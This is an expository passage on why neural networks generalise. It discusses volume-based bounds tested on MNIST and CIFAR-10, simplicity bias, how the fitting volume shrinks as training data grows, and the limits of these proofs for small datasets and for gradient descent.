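The bounds are loose, and those for CIFAR-10 are close to the 50% error expected from guessing, but they rank the three collections correctly. They also rose with the test error when some of the labels were randomised. For the convolutional network on MNIST, the bound implies that V is about 10^−620, compared with an average of 10^−3,010 over all possible labellings. A volume that depends only on the training set therefore gives information about test performance, which a restatement could not do. However, applying the bound to trained networks assumes that the training process samples the fitting region almost uniformly.

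The theorems avoid circularity in a similar way. Their premise is that a small network can compute the target, and it follows that good networks occupy a large volume. Pakman and colleagues are therefore right that volume is not the most basic part of the explanation. But an explanation based on simplicity bias still depends on the task, because the bias helps only if the target is simple. The bias also needs explaining, and the free weights explain it at least in part.

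### What the proofs imply about dataset size

Each new training example removes, on average, a fraction of the total fitting volume equal to Guess and Check's expected test error. That volume never falls below v, the volume of the exact copies of the target, so the expected errors at all dataset sizes add up to at most ln(1/v). In the example with 1,000 hidden units, the sum is at most 2,079.

The guarantee that bad networks hold only a small share of the volume applies only to large datasets. In Madhow and Wang's setting, with the numbers used above, the bound on the share of networks with an error above 10% is useless up to 6.7 million examples. After that, each additional 1,000 examples reduces the bound by a factor of about 10^43. The proofs don't establish whether good networks already dominate with 16 or 600 images, so the only evidence for datasets that small comes from experiments.

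The proofs also do not establish what gradient descent does. Buzaglo and colleagues point out that, once networks that generalise badly hold an exponentially small share of the volume, an algorithm can generalise badly only if it strongly favours them. They do not prove that practical algorithms avoid these networks.
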